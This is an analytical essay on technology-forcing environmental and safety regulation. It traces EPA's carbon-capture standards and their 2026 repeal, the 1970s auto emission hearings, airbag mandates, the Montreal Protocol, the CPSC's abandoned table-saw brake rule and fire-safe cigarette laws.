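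Coal plants planned to run beyond 2038 would have had to cut their annual emission rate by 88.4 percent from January 2032, a figure EPA based on capturing 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. Plants whose owners committed to closing them before 2039 would have needed a 16 percent cut from 2030, which they could achieve by burning 40 percent natural gas. Those closing before 2032 would have been exempt. New gas plants that run most of the time would also have had to match 90 percent capture from 2032. Harvard Law School's energy programme (Harvard EELP 2024) notes that companies could have used any fuel or technology that met the emission rate, though few other methods could cut a coal plant's rate by that much.

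#### The plants offered as proof

Supporters relied mainly on three coal plants. A pilot of about 25 megawatts began capturing carbon at Plant Barry in Alabama in 2011. Its success let Mitsubishi Heavy Industries apply the process on a much larger scale at Petra Nova, near Houston. Boundary Dam Unit 3 in Saskatchewan, with a capacity of a little over 100 megawatts, has had capture equipment since 2014.

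Petra Nova has the most informative record. It treated a side stream of flue gas equivalent to 240 megawatts from a larger coal unit. The Clean Air Task Force, which defends the rule, reports that the project ran from January 2017 to September 2020 and captured 83 percent of the carbon dioxide its owners had planned to capture (CATF, 2025). The share rose from 72 percent in 2017 to 95 percent in 2019 as engineers fixed faults, many of which had also occurred at Boundary Dam. The capture unit caused 28 percent of the unplanned outages. The owners stopped when oil prices fell, because they had been selling the carbon dioxide to an oil field that used it to push out more crude. They later restarted the plant.

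These percentages compare the tonnes captured with the tonnes planned, whereas the rule concerned the share of a plant's emissions captured over a year. Equipment that removes 90 percent of the carbon dioxide whenever it runs can still miss a yearly limit. If it worked for only 90 percent of the hours in which the power plant ran at steady output, it would capture 81 percent over the year. Reliability therefore matters about as much as the removal rate. Petra Nova's improvement in reliability is encouraging, but it comes from one installation treating part of one unit's exhaust.

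#### What the opponents said

Business objections were mostly about scale. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued that nobody had adequately demonstrated 90 percent carbon capture at scale. When EPA issued the rule, Dan Brouillette, then head of the Edison Electric Institute, the trade group for investor-owned utilities, called the technology promising but said it was not ready to deploy across the economy. He added that companies had too little time to permit, finance and build the infrastructure by 2032, as reported in Enlit World's *EPA leans on carbon capture as it releases final power plant pollution*. Constellation Energy, a large power producer, supported the rule.

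Critics also objected that Boundary Dam had spent long periods well below its design capture rate of 90 percent, and that Petra Nova drew its steam and power from a separate gas-fired unit and did not capture that unit's emissions. Both plants had government money and sold carbon dioxide to oil producers, advantages that not every coal plant in the country would have.

By 2025 EPA itself agreed with the opponents. In its repeal proposal, it said that 90 percent capture was not adequately demonstrated and that its costs were not reasonable, as E&E News reported in *Did Trump's assault on regs just knock out CCS?* Defenders of the rule cited case law in response. CATF and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) argued in 2025 that EPA had been right the first time on both points. Columbia University's Sabin Center argued that EPA was wrong to say capture had not been adequately demonstrated,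 and cited Boundary Dam and Petra Nova.

The defenders have the stronger argument about whether the capture equipment works. *Portland Cement* did not require a technology to be in routine use, and the rule's lead time of more than seven years, longer than the cement makers had, gave EPA more room to rely on projections. The defenders' argument is weaker for pipelines and storage. The courts developed their forward-looking test for new plants, which companies build one at a time and can place near suitable storage. A limit that sets one deadline for existing coal plants depends on many operators obtaining pipelines and storage sites at once, and three capture projects provide little evidence about whether they can.

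#### Where the rule stands

No court decided the question. The D.C. Circuit and the Supreme Court both declined to suspend the rule in 2024, and the case was still pending when the new administration set out to repeal it. Administrator Lee Zeldin signed the repeal on 14 September 2026. It removed the limits for existing coal, oil and gas-fired steam plants and the capture-based limits for new gas plants. The EPA (2026) justified the repeal by saying that the technology was not available "at the scale and pace required" and that the costs and timelines were unreasonable. GAO's *Environmental Protection Agency*, a review by Congress's audit office, gives 16 November 2026 as the effective date.

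Twenty-one states have sued to restore the limits (Sorg, 2026, *21 States Sue EPA to Reinstate Climate Pollution Rules for Power Plants*). The court had not ruled by 3 November (Jones, 2026, *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States*). The suit puts the government in an awkward position, because it will probably have to find fault with a technology it has at other times subsidised and promoted (SEJ, 2026, *Trump’s Power Plant Air Rule Revives Old Carbon Capture Dispute*).

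EPA had changed its mind before:

| Year | Action | View of carbon capture |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Standards for new coal plants | Partial capture belongs to the best system |
| 2018 | Proposed revision, never completed | The best system for new coal plants does not include it |
| 2019 | Rule for existing coal plants | Rejected, partly as unreasonably expensive |
| 2024 | Carbon Pollution Standards | 90 percent capture is demonstrated and reasonable in cost |
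| 2026 | Partial repeal | Not available at the necessary scale and pace, and too costly |

The EPA's view of carbon capture changed each time the presidency changed party. Politics was not the only reason, since partial capture at a new plant is easier than 90 percent capture at an old one, and Congress raised the tax credit for stored carbon in 2022. But the main demonstration plants were already running, or had finished their first run, by 2020, and the evidence from them changed much less than the agency's conclusion. The statute lets the EPA administrator decide what is adequately demonstrated, so a working example gives a regulator legal grounds to act but does not require action.

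EPA could also have required less capture. NRDC's *Cheat Sheet on the EPA’s Repeal of Power Plant Carbon Emissions* suggests 80 or 75 percent if 90 percent was too much. The September repeal left in place the 2015 standard for new coal plants, which assumes only partial capture. EPA has proposed to repeal that standard too, arguing that Congress never gave it authority under section 111 to regulate power plants for the sake of the global climate. If that argument succeeds, no demonstration of carbon capture, however good, could support a limit under that section.

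### Do such standards freeze technology?

The best-known attack on BAT standards is *Reforming Environmental Law* (1985), by the law professors Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart. They argued that uniform limits waste billions of dollars a year, because cutting a tonne of pollution costs far more at some plants than at others. Stricter limits for new plants also discourage companies from replacing old, dirty ones. A company that has installed the approved technology has little reason to look for a better one, and may have a reason not to, since a regulator could base a tougher requirement on what it finds. Ackerman and Stewart preferred tradable permits, which reward every additional cut.

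They were replying to Howard Latin, whose *Ideal Versus Real Regulatory Efficiency* appeared in the same volume of the Stanford Law Review. Latin complained that economists compare actual standards, with all their faults, to hypothetical alternatives. A system tailored to each plant's costs and damage would need information that agencies lack and companies have reasons to distort. Uniform standards are cruder, but an agency can write them with less data, defend them in court, and apply them without bargaining with every plant. Wendy Wagner extended the defence in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards* (2000), arguing that regulators can issue and enforce these standards with the knowledge they already have.

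The history of regulating toxic air pollution supports Latin and Wagner's argument. From 1970, the Clean Air Act told EPA to set limits that would protect health with an ample margin of safety, so EPA had to establish what level of each substance was safe. It regulated seven substances in twenty years. In 1990, Congress listed 189 substances and switched to technology-based standards, which required existing plants in the larger categories to do at least as well as the average of the best-performing 12 percent. EPA issued standards for dozens of industries within about a decade.

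The evidence on innovation is mixed. David Popp, in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003), studied patents for scrubbers that remove sulphur dioxide at power plants. Before 1990, when new coal plants had to install scrubbers, inventors made the devices cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur. After Congress introduced tradable permits, inventors improved removal as well, which is close to what Ackerman and Stewart would have predicted. But Margaret Taylor, Edward Rubin and David Hounshell, in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (2005), found that the older standards had already prompted a lot of invention and that trading did not produce a comparable increase. Standards seem able to create a market for a kind of device while giving its makers little reason to exceed the required level.

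Legislators have tried to reduce the freezing effect by scheduling revisions. EPA must review its section 111 standards at least every eight years, the European Union aims to update its reference documents about as often, and Top Runner bases each new target on the best product at the time. A schedule helps only if the agency keeps to it. EPA left its wastewater limits for power plants largely unchanged from 1982 to 2015, and in 2019 a federal appeals court struck down parts of the update because the agency still accepted settling ponds, an outdated method, as the best available technology for some waste.

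Equivalence clauses help keep a rule from locking in one technology between revisions. Section 111 generally forbids EPA to require a particular device, and European permits may not prescribe one either. Where emissions are impractical to measure, EPA can prescribe equipment or a working practice, but a company may use an alternative if it proves that the alternative reduces emissions at least as much. Such a clause depends on a test method that both sides accept, and it does not reward a company for reducing emissions further.

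Revising a standard can even strengthen a company's motive to hide a discovery, because revealing a cleaner method may raise its own future costs. The motive is weaker when the company with the best technology gains from a stricter rule, as a manufacturer can under the Top Runner program when its rivals have to catch up. But an outside supplier wants the regulator to see its device, as the makers of California's exhaust converters did.

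## Mandates issued before the technology was ready

In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to meet emission limits that no car on the market could meet. Earlier federal laws had allowed only limits in line with existing technology. In 1967 the secretary of health, education and welfare testified that waiting for the industry had not worked very well, and that the state of the art had "tended to meander along" until some regulation "took it by the hand". Judge Leventhal quoted this testimony in the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973).

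The Clean Air Act of 1970 required hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from 1975 models to be at least 90 percent below the limits for 1970 models. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90 percent by 1976. The new limits were 0.41 grams per mile for hydrocarbons, 3.4 for carbon monoxide and 0.4 for nitrogen oxides. Carmakers could use any engine or device that met them. In *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, Johnson (2016) calls the Act probably the most famous piece of technology-forcing legislation in American history. The Supreme Court accepted the approach in 1976, when it held that states could set limits for factories and power plants even if no commercially feasible technology could yet meet them.

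In case companies could not meet the 1975 limits, Congress let EPA's administrator suspend the limits once, for one year, on four conditions. The suspension had to be essential to the public interest, and the companies had to have made "all good faith efforts". The applicant had to establish that effective technology was not available in time, and a study by the National Academy of Sciences, together with other information, must not have indicated that it was.

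The National Academy of Sciences and EPA agreed on a demanding definition of feasibility. It required that someone be able to design a system that met the limits, mass-produce it, and keep it working safely for five years or 50,000 miles, whichever came first.

### What the suspension hearings brought out

When the carmakers applied for a suspension in 1972, nobody outside the companies knew how far their research had progressed. The carmakers also knew little about one another's progress, because the 1969 consent decree had stopped them from sharing research on emissions. Vinsel argues in *Establishing the State of the Art* that EPA filled this gap itself through its technical assessments and the hearings it held between 1972 and 1975.

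At the first hearings, in April 1972, EPA obtained results for 384 test cars from 13 vehicle manufacturers and another 116 from suppliers of catalysts and similar equipment. It had to subpoena many of these companies. Only one of the 500 cars met the limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, and none had run for 50,000 miles. EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, still refused the suspension in May because he thought the companies could probably comply by 1975 with the technology they had.

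A court sent that decision back, and in March 1973 EPA held two more weeks of hearings. Ruckelshaus set out the new evidence in his second decision, which appears in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). Six General Motors cars had now completed 50,000 miles. Three met the limits at the end, and two more came close. The Academy estimated that the controls on a 1975 car with a catalyst would cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 car, including $57 for the catalyst itself.

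The hearings also let EPA check the companies' claims against their own records. Chrysler said up to 40 percent of catalysts had failed in its tests. EPA found that Chrysler's test cycles had broken components about ten times as often as ordinary driving. It also found that one badly melted catalyst still removed 70 percent of the hydrocarbons and 90 percent of the carbon monoxide.

Suppliers wanted to sell catalysts, which gave them a reason to contradict their customers, but doing so was risky. A witness for Engelhard Industries, a leading catalyst maker, said Chrysler had refused to buy from it partly because Engelhard had testified aggressively the year before. EPA subpoenaed six volumes of Chrysler documents and held two extra days of hearings on the charge. It learned that Chrysler had been spending about a third as much on emission control, per dollar of sales, as Ford and General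 Motors. Ruckelshaus wrote that this seriously troubled him.

The suppliers were most persuasive when they spoke against their own interest. Walker Manufacturing and W. R. Grace, which both stood to profit from an early mandate, warned that putting catalysts on every car at once could cause production problems. Ruckelshaus said he might have discounted the warning if it had come only from the carmakers.

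EPA's engineers also passed solutions from one company to another. *Engineering the Environment*, by the historian Jongmin Lee (2013), describes how they analysed failed converters and suggested repairs. When the ceramic core of some Ford converters slipped out of its casing, they recommended the clamshell mounting that Chrysler used. So the hearings probably advanced the state of the art as well as recording it.

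### Who must prove that technology is available

The carmakers had challenged the May 1972 refusal in court, and the D.C. Circuit ruled in February 1973. The Act required the companies to prove that the technology was not available. Judge Leventhal agreed that they should produce the evidence, because they held the test data. But they had already produced it, and it showed that almost every car had failed. He held that EPA could not then demand something close to proof beyond reasonable doubt, and that the companies only had to show that the technology was more likely than not unavailable.

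EPA could answer with a forecast. Leventhal rejected General Motors' argument that "available" meant available in 1972. He reasoned that engineers could keep improving a system during the two years or so before production. But if the agency wanted its forecast to outweigh test results, it had to show that its forecasting method was reliable.

EPA's method started with a car's emissions at 4,000 miles, when the engine had settled down, and multiplied them by a deterioration factor to estimate emissions at 50,000 miles:

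emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

The answer depended heavily on that factor. EPA used 0.80 for hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, meaning the cars would get cleaner with age, while the Academy used 2.5. EPA put one Chrysler test car at 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles. At 50,000 miles, such a car would emit about 0.22 grams per mile and pass easily with a factor of 0.80, but would emit about 0.68 grams and fail with a factor of 2.5.

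The court found other weaknesses. General Motors had done little testing of the type of catalyst EPA preferred, so the agency assumed that a converter tested mainly on Fords would clean the raw exhaust of a General Motors engine equally well. It dropped some poor readings from the Chrysler car because parts other than the catalyst had malfunctioned, although parts malfunction in ordinary cars too. EPA gave no margin of error and did not adequately explain why it disagreed with the Academy's conclusion that the technology was not yet available.

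Leventhal also considered which mistake would do more harm. The Academy expected a one-year delay to have little effect on total pollution, because 1974 cars would already emit far less than uncontrolled ones. Wrongly refusing a suspension could lead to job losses and hurt the company that had tried hardest. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If General Motors failed at the last moment, EPA would probably relax the limits for everyone, and Ford would be left with cars that cost more and drove worse than its rivals'. The court therefore held that the risk of wrongly refusing a suspension outweighed the risk of wrongly granting one.

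This weighing applied only to a one-year delay followed by a firm deadline. Where waiting would do more harm, the same reasoning could favour the regulator. Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed that the case should go back to EPA but thought judges were not competent to assess deterioration factors. He would have required the agency to let the companies challenge its methods before it decided.

EPA's second forecast is an example of a defensible one. The agency sent the companies its proposed method on 9 March 1973, met their engineers and changed many of the features they disputed. It assessed each family of engines instead of relying on a single best car. It then simulated the official tests about 250,000 times, varying the results as real tests vary, and counted a model as able to comply only at 95 percent confidence. EPA estimated that General Motors could meet the 1975 limits with at least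 93 percent of its sales, Ford with 55 percent, American Motors and International Harvester with 26 percent each, and Chrysler with none. The industry total was 66 percent, which Ruckelshaus thought too low to satisfy demand for new cars.

### The delays and what they achieved

Ruckelshaus granted the suspension in April 1973 and set interim limits. He made the California limits strict enough to require catalysts on all cars sold there, about a tenth of the national market, so that every company would gain experience producing catalysts. Most cars elsewhere could comply without them.

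| Grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim national limit, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim California limit, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original limit in the 1970 Act | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |

Lead coats a catalyst and stops it working, so EPA also had to require oil companies to make lead-free petrol generally available by July 1974.

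EPA and Congress repeatedly postponed the deadlines. EPA suspended the nitrogen oxide limit in July 1973, and Congress relaxed the schedule in 1974 after the Arab oil embargo. EPA granted another suspension in 1975 because its researchers had found that catalysts could emit sulphuric acid. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 put off the full hydrocarbon cut until 1980 and the carbon monoxide cut until 1981 (Lee, Hounshell and Veloso, 2007, *Innovation and Technology Policy*). They also weakened the nitrogen oxide limit for 1981 from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile.

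Carmakers did not meet the 1970 mandate's limits on schedule. But they put catalysts on most new American cars for 1975, only five years after Congress acted, and by 1981 they were meeting the original limits for two of the three pollutants.

### The same carmakers and the airbag

During the same years, another federal agency tried to force a safety technology on the same companies. In 1970 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered them to install "passive" systems, which protect occupants without the driver doing anything, for front seats by July 1973 and for all other seats a year later. The rule was a performance standard that limited how much injury a dummy could suffer in a frontal crash at up to 30 miles per hour, but officials made it clear that they expected airbags.

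General Motors fitted airbags to 1,000 Chevrolets for field tests in the 1973 model year and offered them as an option on some models from 1974 to 1976. Only about 10,000 buyers chose them, and the company dropped the option. Chrysler made airbags standard in its American-built cars in 1988. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) reports that airbags did not become compulsory until nearly 20 years after the first mandate.

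Lee and colleagues call this pair of cases close to an ideal natural experiment. They searched American patents by keyword and technical class, read the abstracts to remove irrelevant ones, and found 2,108 patents on emission control and 6,357 on car safety that companies applied for between 1968 and 1998. They estimated how the number of patents varied with the previous year's cost of complying with the rules, which they used as a measure of strictness. The model also controlled for the overall number of car patents and differences between years.

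Patenting in both fields rose in the 1970s and 1990s and fell in the 1980s, when the government eased its pressure. Higher compliance costs were associated with more safety patents, including airbag patents, but not with more seatbelt patents. For emission control, Lee and colleagues found no significant link between compliance costs and patenting. They argue that averaging over 30 years hides the effect, because the 1980s brought few new emission rules. As support, they point out that emission patents were unusually numerous in the 1970s and 1990s and peaked one to three years before new limits took effect.

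That timing fits technology-forcing. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell similarly found that power-plant regulation, and even the expectation of it, stimulated invention more than public research spending did. But the evidence on cars is weaker than the natural experiment suggests, because the comparison between years also reflects anything else that changed, such as the price of oil. And if strict rules increased patenting in both fields, patents cannot explain why catalysts became universal in the 1970s and airbags did not.

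Gerard and Lave attribute the difference to politics and procedure rather than to the complexity or cost of the devices. EPA could grant only one short suspension, and any longer delay needed an Act of Congress, whereas NHTSA could postpone its own deadlines. Carmakers therefore had more reason to believe that EPA would enforce its deadlines, and more to gain from fighting NHTSA. Lee and colleagues object that this explanation treats the technology as a "black box". Companies can introduce a device before they and their suppliers have solved all its problems, and General Motors dropped airbags partly because of a controversy over the danger they posed to people sitting out of position.

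Both accounts probably contain some truth, but Gerard and Lave's better explains the timing. Airbags had reached customers by 1974, when no carmaker could meet the original nitrogen oxide limit, yet it was the airbag rule that collapsed. In 1972 a federal appeals court had also sent the airbag rule back to NHTSA. The court accepted that the agency could force new technology, but found the test dummy specification too loose to give repeatable results. The lawyers Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst describe how court defeats like this one led NHTSA to turn from rulemaking to recalls of defective cars. When it returned to rulemaking decades later, it mostly required companies to use existing technology more widely.

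### The Montreal Protocol as a mixed case

Industries used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer, to cool refrigerators, clean electronics, make foam and propel sprays. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to freeze CFC use and then halve it by the end of the century. The agreement covered several industries, some of which had much better substitutes than others.

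CFCs were easiest to replace in spray cans. The United States had banned them from most spray cans in 1978, and Lee and colleagues note that companies responded with other propellants and with pumps that were cheaper than the systems they replaced. Home air conditioners already used a related chemical, HCFC-22, that does much less damage to ozone. The leading candidate to replace CFCs in refrigerators and car air conditioners was HFC-134a. Chemists knew how to make it, but nobody produced it commercially and toxicity tests were incomplete. Electronics companies had no general replacement for the CFC they used as a solvent.

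DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, looked for substitutes in the 1970s but cut back the work around 1980, when further regulation seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could bring substitutes to market in about five years if regulation created demand for them, and that they would cost several times as much as CFCs. This forecast was useful because DuPont was the company best placed to estimate cost and timing, but it still had no working product to show for the hardest uses.

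The treaty required governments to review the limits regularly in light of new science and technology. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives much of the credit for the later cuts to the panels of technical experts that supported these reviews. Many members were engineers from companies that used CFCs. The panels went through the uses one by one, compared what each company had tried, and estimated how quickly the other companies could follow. In 1989 they reported that industry could eliminate nearly all use of the main CFCs by 2000. Governments adopted that date in 1990, and in 1992 they brought it forward to 1996 for industrialised countries.

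Scientific evidence also supported deeper cuts. By 1988 researchers had tied the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs, and DuPont had announced that it would stop making them. The panels were only partly responsible for the later cuts, but they gave negotiators grounds to believe each new deadline was achievable. The first limits came before most of the substitutes, and evidence that the substitutes worked then helped governments tighten the limits.

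### How much existed beforehand

When Congress passed the 1970 limits, engineers already knew that catalysts could clean exhaust, but, as Johnson writes, no technology existed that could meet the limits. California had approved three catalytic converters in 1964, and Universal Oil Products, W. R. Grace and Walker, which had helped develop them, all gave evidence again in 1973. According to Lee, some Ford engineers tested Engelhard's platinum converter in the late 1960s, but senior managers had little interest in new technology unless customers seemed willing to pay for it. Nobody had yet shown that a converter could cut emissions by 90 percent, last for 50,000 miles or be fitted to millions of cars.

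The prior work was weakest for nitrogen oxides. Early converters burned off leftover fuel and carbon monoxide, but removing nitrogen oxides required a different chemical reaction. Carmakers, EPA and the Academy agreed in 1973 that there had been little progress on removing them. The nitrogen oxide limit was the only one of the three that Congress eventually weakened as well as delayed.

Regulators therefore did not need a full demonstration of feasibility to issue a mandate, but each of these mandates followed some technical progress. Catalysts and airbags existed as prototypes, and CFC substitutes ranged from products on sale to chemicals known only in the laboratory. These are also famous cases, and mandates that failed to produce new technology are easier to forget. California's later requirement for zero-emission cars had mixed results. Lee and colleagues credit it with encouraging hybrids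 and other very clean cars, but the state had to revise it repeatedly because the zero-emission technology was not ready.

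## Demonstrated devices that regulators did not require

A brake that stops a table saw's blade within milliseconds of the blade touching skin has existed since 1999 and has been on sale since 2004. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) spent more than 20 years considering whether to require one, then dropped the idea in 2025. The lack of a device had been the obstacle for Harold Kennedy in 1953, but it wasn't the obstacle here, so this case tests whether showing that a device is feasible is enough to produce a rule.

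### How the saw brake works

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the operator pushes wood into it by hand. Stephen Gass, a patent attorney and amateur woodworker with a doctorate in physics, designed a system that puts a small electrical signal on the blade. When a hand touches the blade, the signal changes and a brake jams a block of aluminium into the teeth. This stops the blade in less than five milliseconds, and the blade's momentum drops it below the table. Adler (2017) recounts in *Statement Of Commissioner Robert S. Adler on the CPSC Proposed Mandatory Standard* that Gass tried the system on hot dogs and then on his own finger, which needed only a sticking plaster.

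Each time the brake stops the blade, it uses up a cartridge costing about $95 and usually ruins the blade. Replacing both takes about 15 minutes, according to Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices*. Wet wood can set the brake off, so the saws have a bypass mode that disables it temporarily. The brake becomes active again whenever the saw restarts, but some users may bypass it unnecessarily.

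Gass spent several years trying to license the system to the big toolmakers, but none adopted it. In November 2004 he and two colleagues began selling their own saws under the name SawStop.

### The proposed rule

Gass and his partners petitioned the CPSC for a performance standard in April 2003, before the first SawStop saw went on sale. The agency opened a rulemaking in October 2011. It published a full proposal in May 2017, after a 3–2 vote, and a revised one in November 2023, after a 3–1 vote.

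Under both proposals, a blade could cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into a test probe that approached it at one metre per second. The limit was based on a finding by UL, a product-testing organisation, that cuts deeper than 4 millimetres tend to need complex treatment. The CPSC's staff subtracted half a millimetre because the probe represents the flesh under the outer layer of skin. They connected the probe to a circuit that imitates the electrical properties of a human body, then pushed the probe into running saws. A SawStop saw cut 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres deep, and a Bosch saw that fired its blade downwards cut 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres deep, according to the Federal Register's *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023).

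The agency therefore had a measurable limit, a test method and two different devices that passed. But feasibility alone does not satisfy its statute, which also requires the CPSC to find that the industry's voluntary standard is inadequate, that the benefits of a rule bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome requirement would be enough.

The voluntary standard had required better blade guards since 2010. The CPSC found that emergency departments still treated about 30,000 blade injuries a year from 2010 to 2021, with no significant trend. Users take the guards off, sometimes because a particular cut requires it. However, the agency's study of injuries in 2017 suggested that saws without the new guards were about seven times as likely to injure someone. The staff discounted this result because the study covered only one year and more cautious people may have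 bought the newer saws.

### The agency's estimates

The CPSC estimated that table saw blades cause 49,176 medically treated injuries a year, about 9 percent of them amputations. It put the annual cost to society at $3.97 billion, 69 percent of which was for pain and suffering, which it valued using jury awards.

It then compared costs and benefits for one saw over its working life. Bench saws, which are small and portable, make up most sales. Contractor saws are larger, and cabinet saws are the heaviest.

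| Per saw | Bench | Contractor | Cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of injuries | $3,503 | $5,750 | $12,865 |
| Benefit if the brake prevents 90 percent of that cost | $3,153 | $5,175 | $11,579 |
| Extra manufacturing cost | $193–651 | $321–1,002 | $321–1,002 |
| Total cost of the rule | $338–1,210 | $531–1,376 | $576–1,276 |

The total includes replacement parts and the loss to people who would no longer buy a saw at the higher price. It excludes royalties to patent holders, which economists treat as a transfer of money rather than a cost to society.

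The agency estimated the net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. The agency wrote that it assumed the brake would be 90 percent effective, but the table behind that range subtracts costs from the value of preventing every injury. With 90 percent effectiveness, the same numbers give about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion, so the benefits still comfortably exceed the costs on the agency's assumptions.

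### Patents and the fear of a monopoly

Gass had patented his invention, and SawStop enforced the patents. In January 2017, four months before the first full proposal, the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing its saw because it infringed two of the patents. The ban took one of the two devices that had passed the CPSC's test off the American market.

Robert Adler, a commissioner who voted for the 2017 proposal, thought the problem was manageable. SawStop had pledged that once a rule was issued, it would license its technology to any company that asked and charge no more than 8 percent of a saw's wholesale price. The staff estimated that this would add $37 to $57 to a typical bench saw. Adler also thought other designs could meet the limit. The 2023 proposal cited as an example an electromagnetic system from the Austrian firm Felder that detects a hand before it touches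 the blade, although Felder sold it only on a saw costing more than $25,000.

In February 2024, SawStop offered to give up a key patent, No. 9,724,840, when a proposed safety rule took effect (*SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2024). The company said it would not let the patent be "an obstacle to a safer future" (*SawStop offers patent as CPSC considers rule*, Woodshop News). But competitors would have had to design their saws and tool up to make them before the rule took effect, while the patent was still in force.

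Three months later, SawStop sued Felder over three other patents. Two commissioners who opposed the rule responded in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) that SawStop had offered one of more than 100 patents, and that its chief executive had told a CPSC hearing, "We are not a gatekeeper." They concluded that the company was "very much a gatekeeper" and that a rule would cost consumers more than the agency had been led to believe.

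The lawsuit weakened the case for the rule, since the agency had just named Felder as evidence of competition. California had avoided this problem in 1960 by requiring exhaust controls only after two devices won approval. The CPSC has no power to license patents or control prices, so it had to rely on SawStop's promises. Adler himself called it an open question whether the agency should seek a firmer commitment.

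Still, patents do not fully explain the outcome. By 2023, some of SawStop's patents had expired, and Altendorf, a German company, was selling a saw that uses cameras to detect hands. The agency gave up in 2025, when the monopoly argument was probably weaker than it had been in 2003.

### Price, industry opposition and politics

The CPSC expected a mandatory standard to raise the price of the cheapest bench saws from about $139 to $400 or more. It predicted that sales of all table saws would fall by 17 to 50 percent. Only about 66 of the 437 comments on the 2017 proposal supported a mandatory standard. Some opponents owned a SawStop saw but thought other people should be free to buy a cheaper one.

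Adler replied that buyers know a blade can cut them but misjudge how easily it happens, for example when a board jerks and pulls a hand in. He added that other people pay roughly $1 billion of the injury costs each year through insurance premiums and taxes. The injured users still bear most of the cost, which made an argument about personal choice easier to defend.

Manufacturers also controlled much of the voluntary standard that the CPSC had to consider first. UL spent almost five years on a test for saw brakes and proposed a requirement in 2015 and 2016 with the support of the CPSC's staff, but it failed both votes. Richard Trumka, a commissioner who supported the rule, suggested in *CPSC's Historic Table Saw Rule Could Provide Greatest Net Benefits of Any Rule* (2023) that companies feared lawsuits over their other saws if they sold safer ones. He also pointed out that several had developed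 safety features through a joint venture.

President Trump removed the CPSC's three Democratic commissioners in May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”* (2025). On 20 August the agency announced that it would withdraw the saw rule and several others. In the announcement (CPSC, 2025), Peter Feldman, the acting chairman, said the agency would not "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". SawStop belonged to a German company by then. Feldman later said in *Remarks of Acting Chairman Peter A Feldman* that the saw proposal had "risked creating a government-sanctioned monopoly". The National Consumers League's *CPSC Abandons Critical Safety Rulemakings, Leaving Consumers at Risk* called the withdrawals a matter of "politics and cruelty".

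The commission formally withdrew the proposed rule on 29 September 2025. In the notice in the Federal Register (2025), it stated only that it does not intend to issue a final rule and that any future attempt would need a new proposal. The notice contains no finding that the brake does not work or that its costs exceed its benefits.

The change of control explains why the rule died in 2025, but by then it had gone unfinished for 22 years, during which each party had held the presidency twice. The earlier delay had more to do with price, patents, the industry's votes and a statute that gave opponents many points to contest. Adler also mentions changes in the commission's membership and a period when it lacked enough members to act. The demonstration showed that a saw could stop in time, but the remaining objections were about who would pay, who would profit and whether the government should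 decide.

### Fire-safe cigarettes

American states also took decades to require fire-safe cigarettes, but eventually all of them did. An ordinary cigarette keeps burning when nobody is smoking it, so it can set fire to a bed or chair. *“Fire Safer” Cigarettes* (Alpert, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005) reports that fires started by cigarettes killed 830 civilians in the United States in 2001, and that two in five victims were not the smoker.

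In 1979, after a cigarette fire in his Massachusetts district killed five children and their parents, Congressman Joseph Moakley introduced a bill to let the CPSC regulate cigarettes as a fire hazard. The bill failed. In 1984 Congress instead passed an Act that set up a study group, which concluded in 1987 that a less fire-prone cigarette was technically feasible and might be economically feasible. A second Act in 1990 required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop a test method. Neither Act gave any agency the power to require safer cigarettes. Moakley tried again without success in 1994 and 1999, according to Insurance Journal's *Safety Group Urges Others to Follow N.Y. Lead to Curb Cigarette-Caused Fires* (2004).

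Tobacco companies argued that fire-safe cigarettes were infeasible, would be more toxic and would not sell. Internal documents made public after a 1998 legal settlement show that the companies had made one years before.

#### What changed between 1987 and 2004

The study group had listed design changes that might work, such as less dense tobacco and less porous paper, but in January 2000 Philip Morris, the largest American manufacturer, said that it knew how to make a safer cigarette and would test-market one. The version it sold under the Merit brand had thin bands of extra paper that restrict oxygen, so the cigarette tends to go out when nobody draws on it.

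In August 2000 New York passed a law requiring cigarettes to be "substantially less likely" to start a fire. Assemblyman Pete Grannis had first introduced such a bill in 1984. Officials still had to define the phrase. NIST's *Standard reference cigarettes for quality control of ignition test results (2000s)* describes how the institute adapted its earlier test method for the state. A tester places a lit cigarette on layers of filter paper, which absorb heat as a mattress would, and watches whether it burns to the end. The tester does this with 40 cigarettes, and the brand passes if at least 30 go out early. ASTM International, a private standards body, adopted the method in 2002, and New York's rule took effect in June 2004.

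Technical feasibility had been known since 1987, but a commercial product, a finished test and a legislature willing to act all appeared only around 2000, too close together to show which mattered most. The test method alone was not enough, because NIST had an early version in the 1990s and Congress still did not act.

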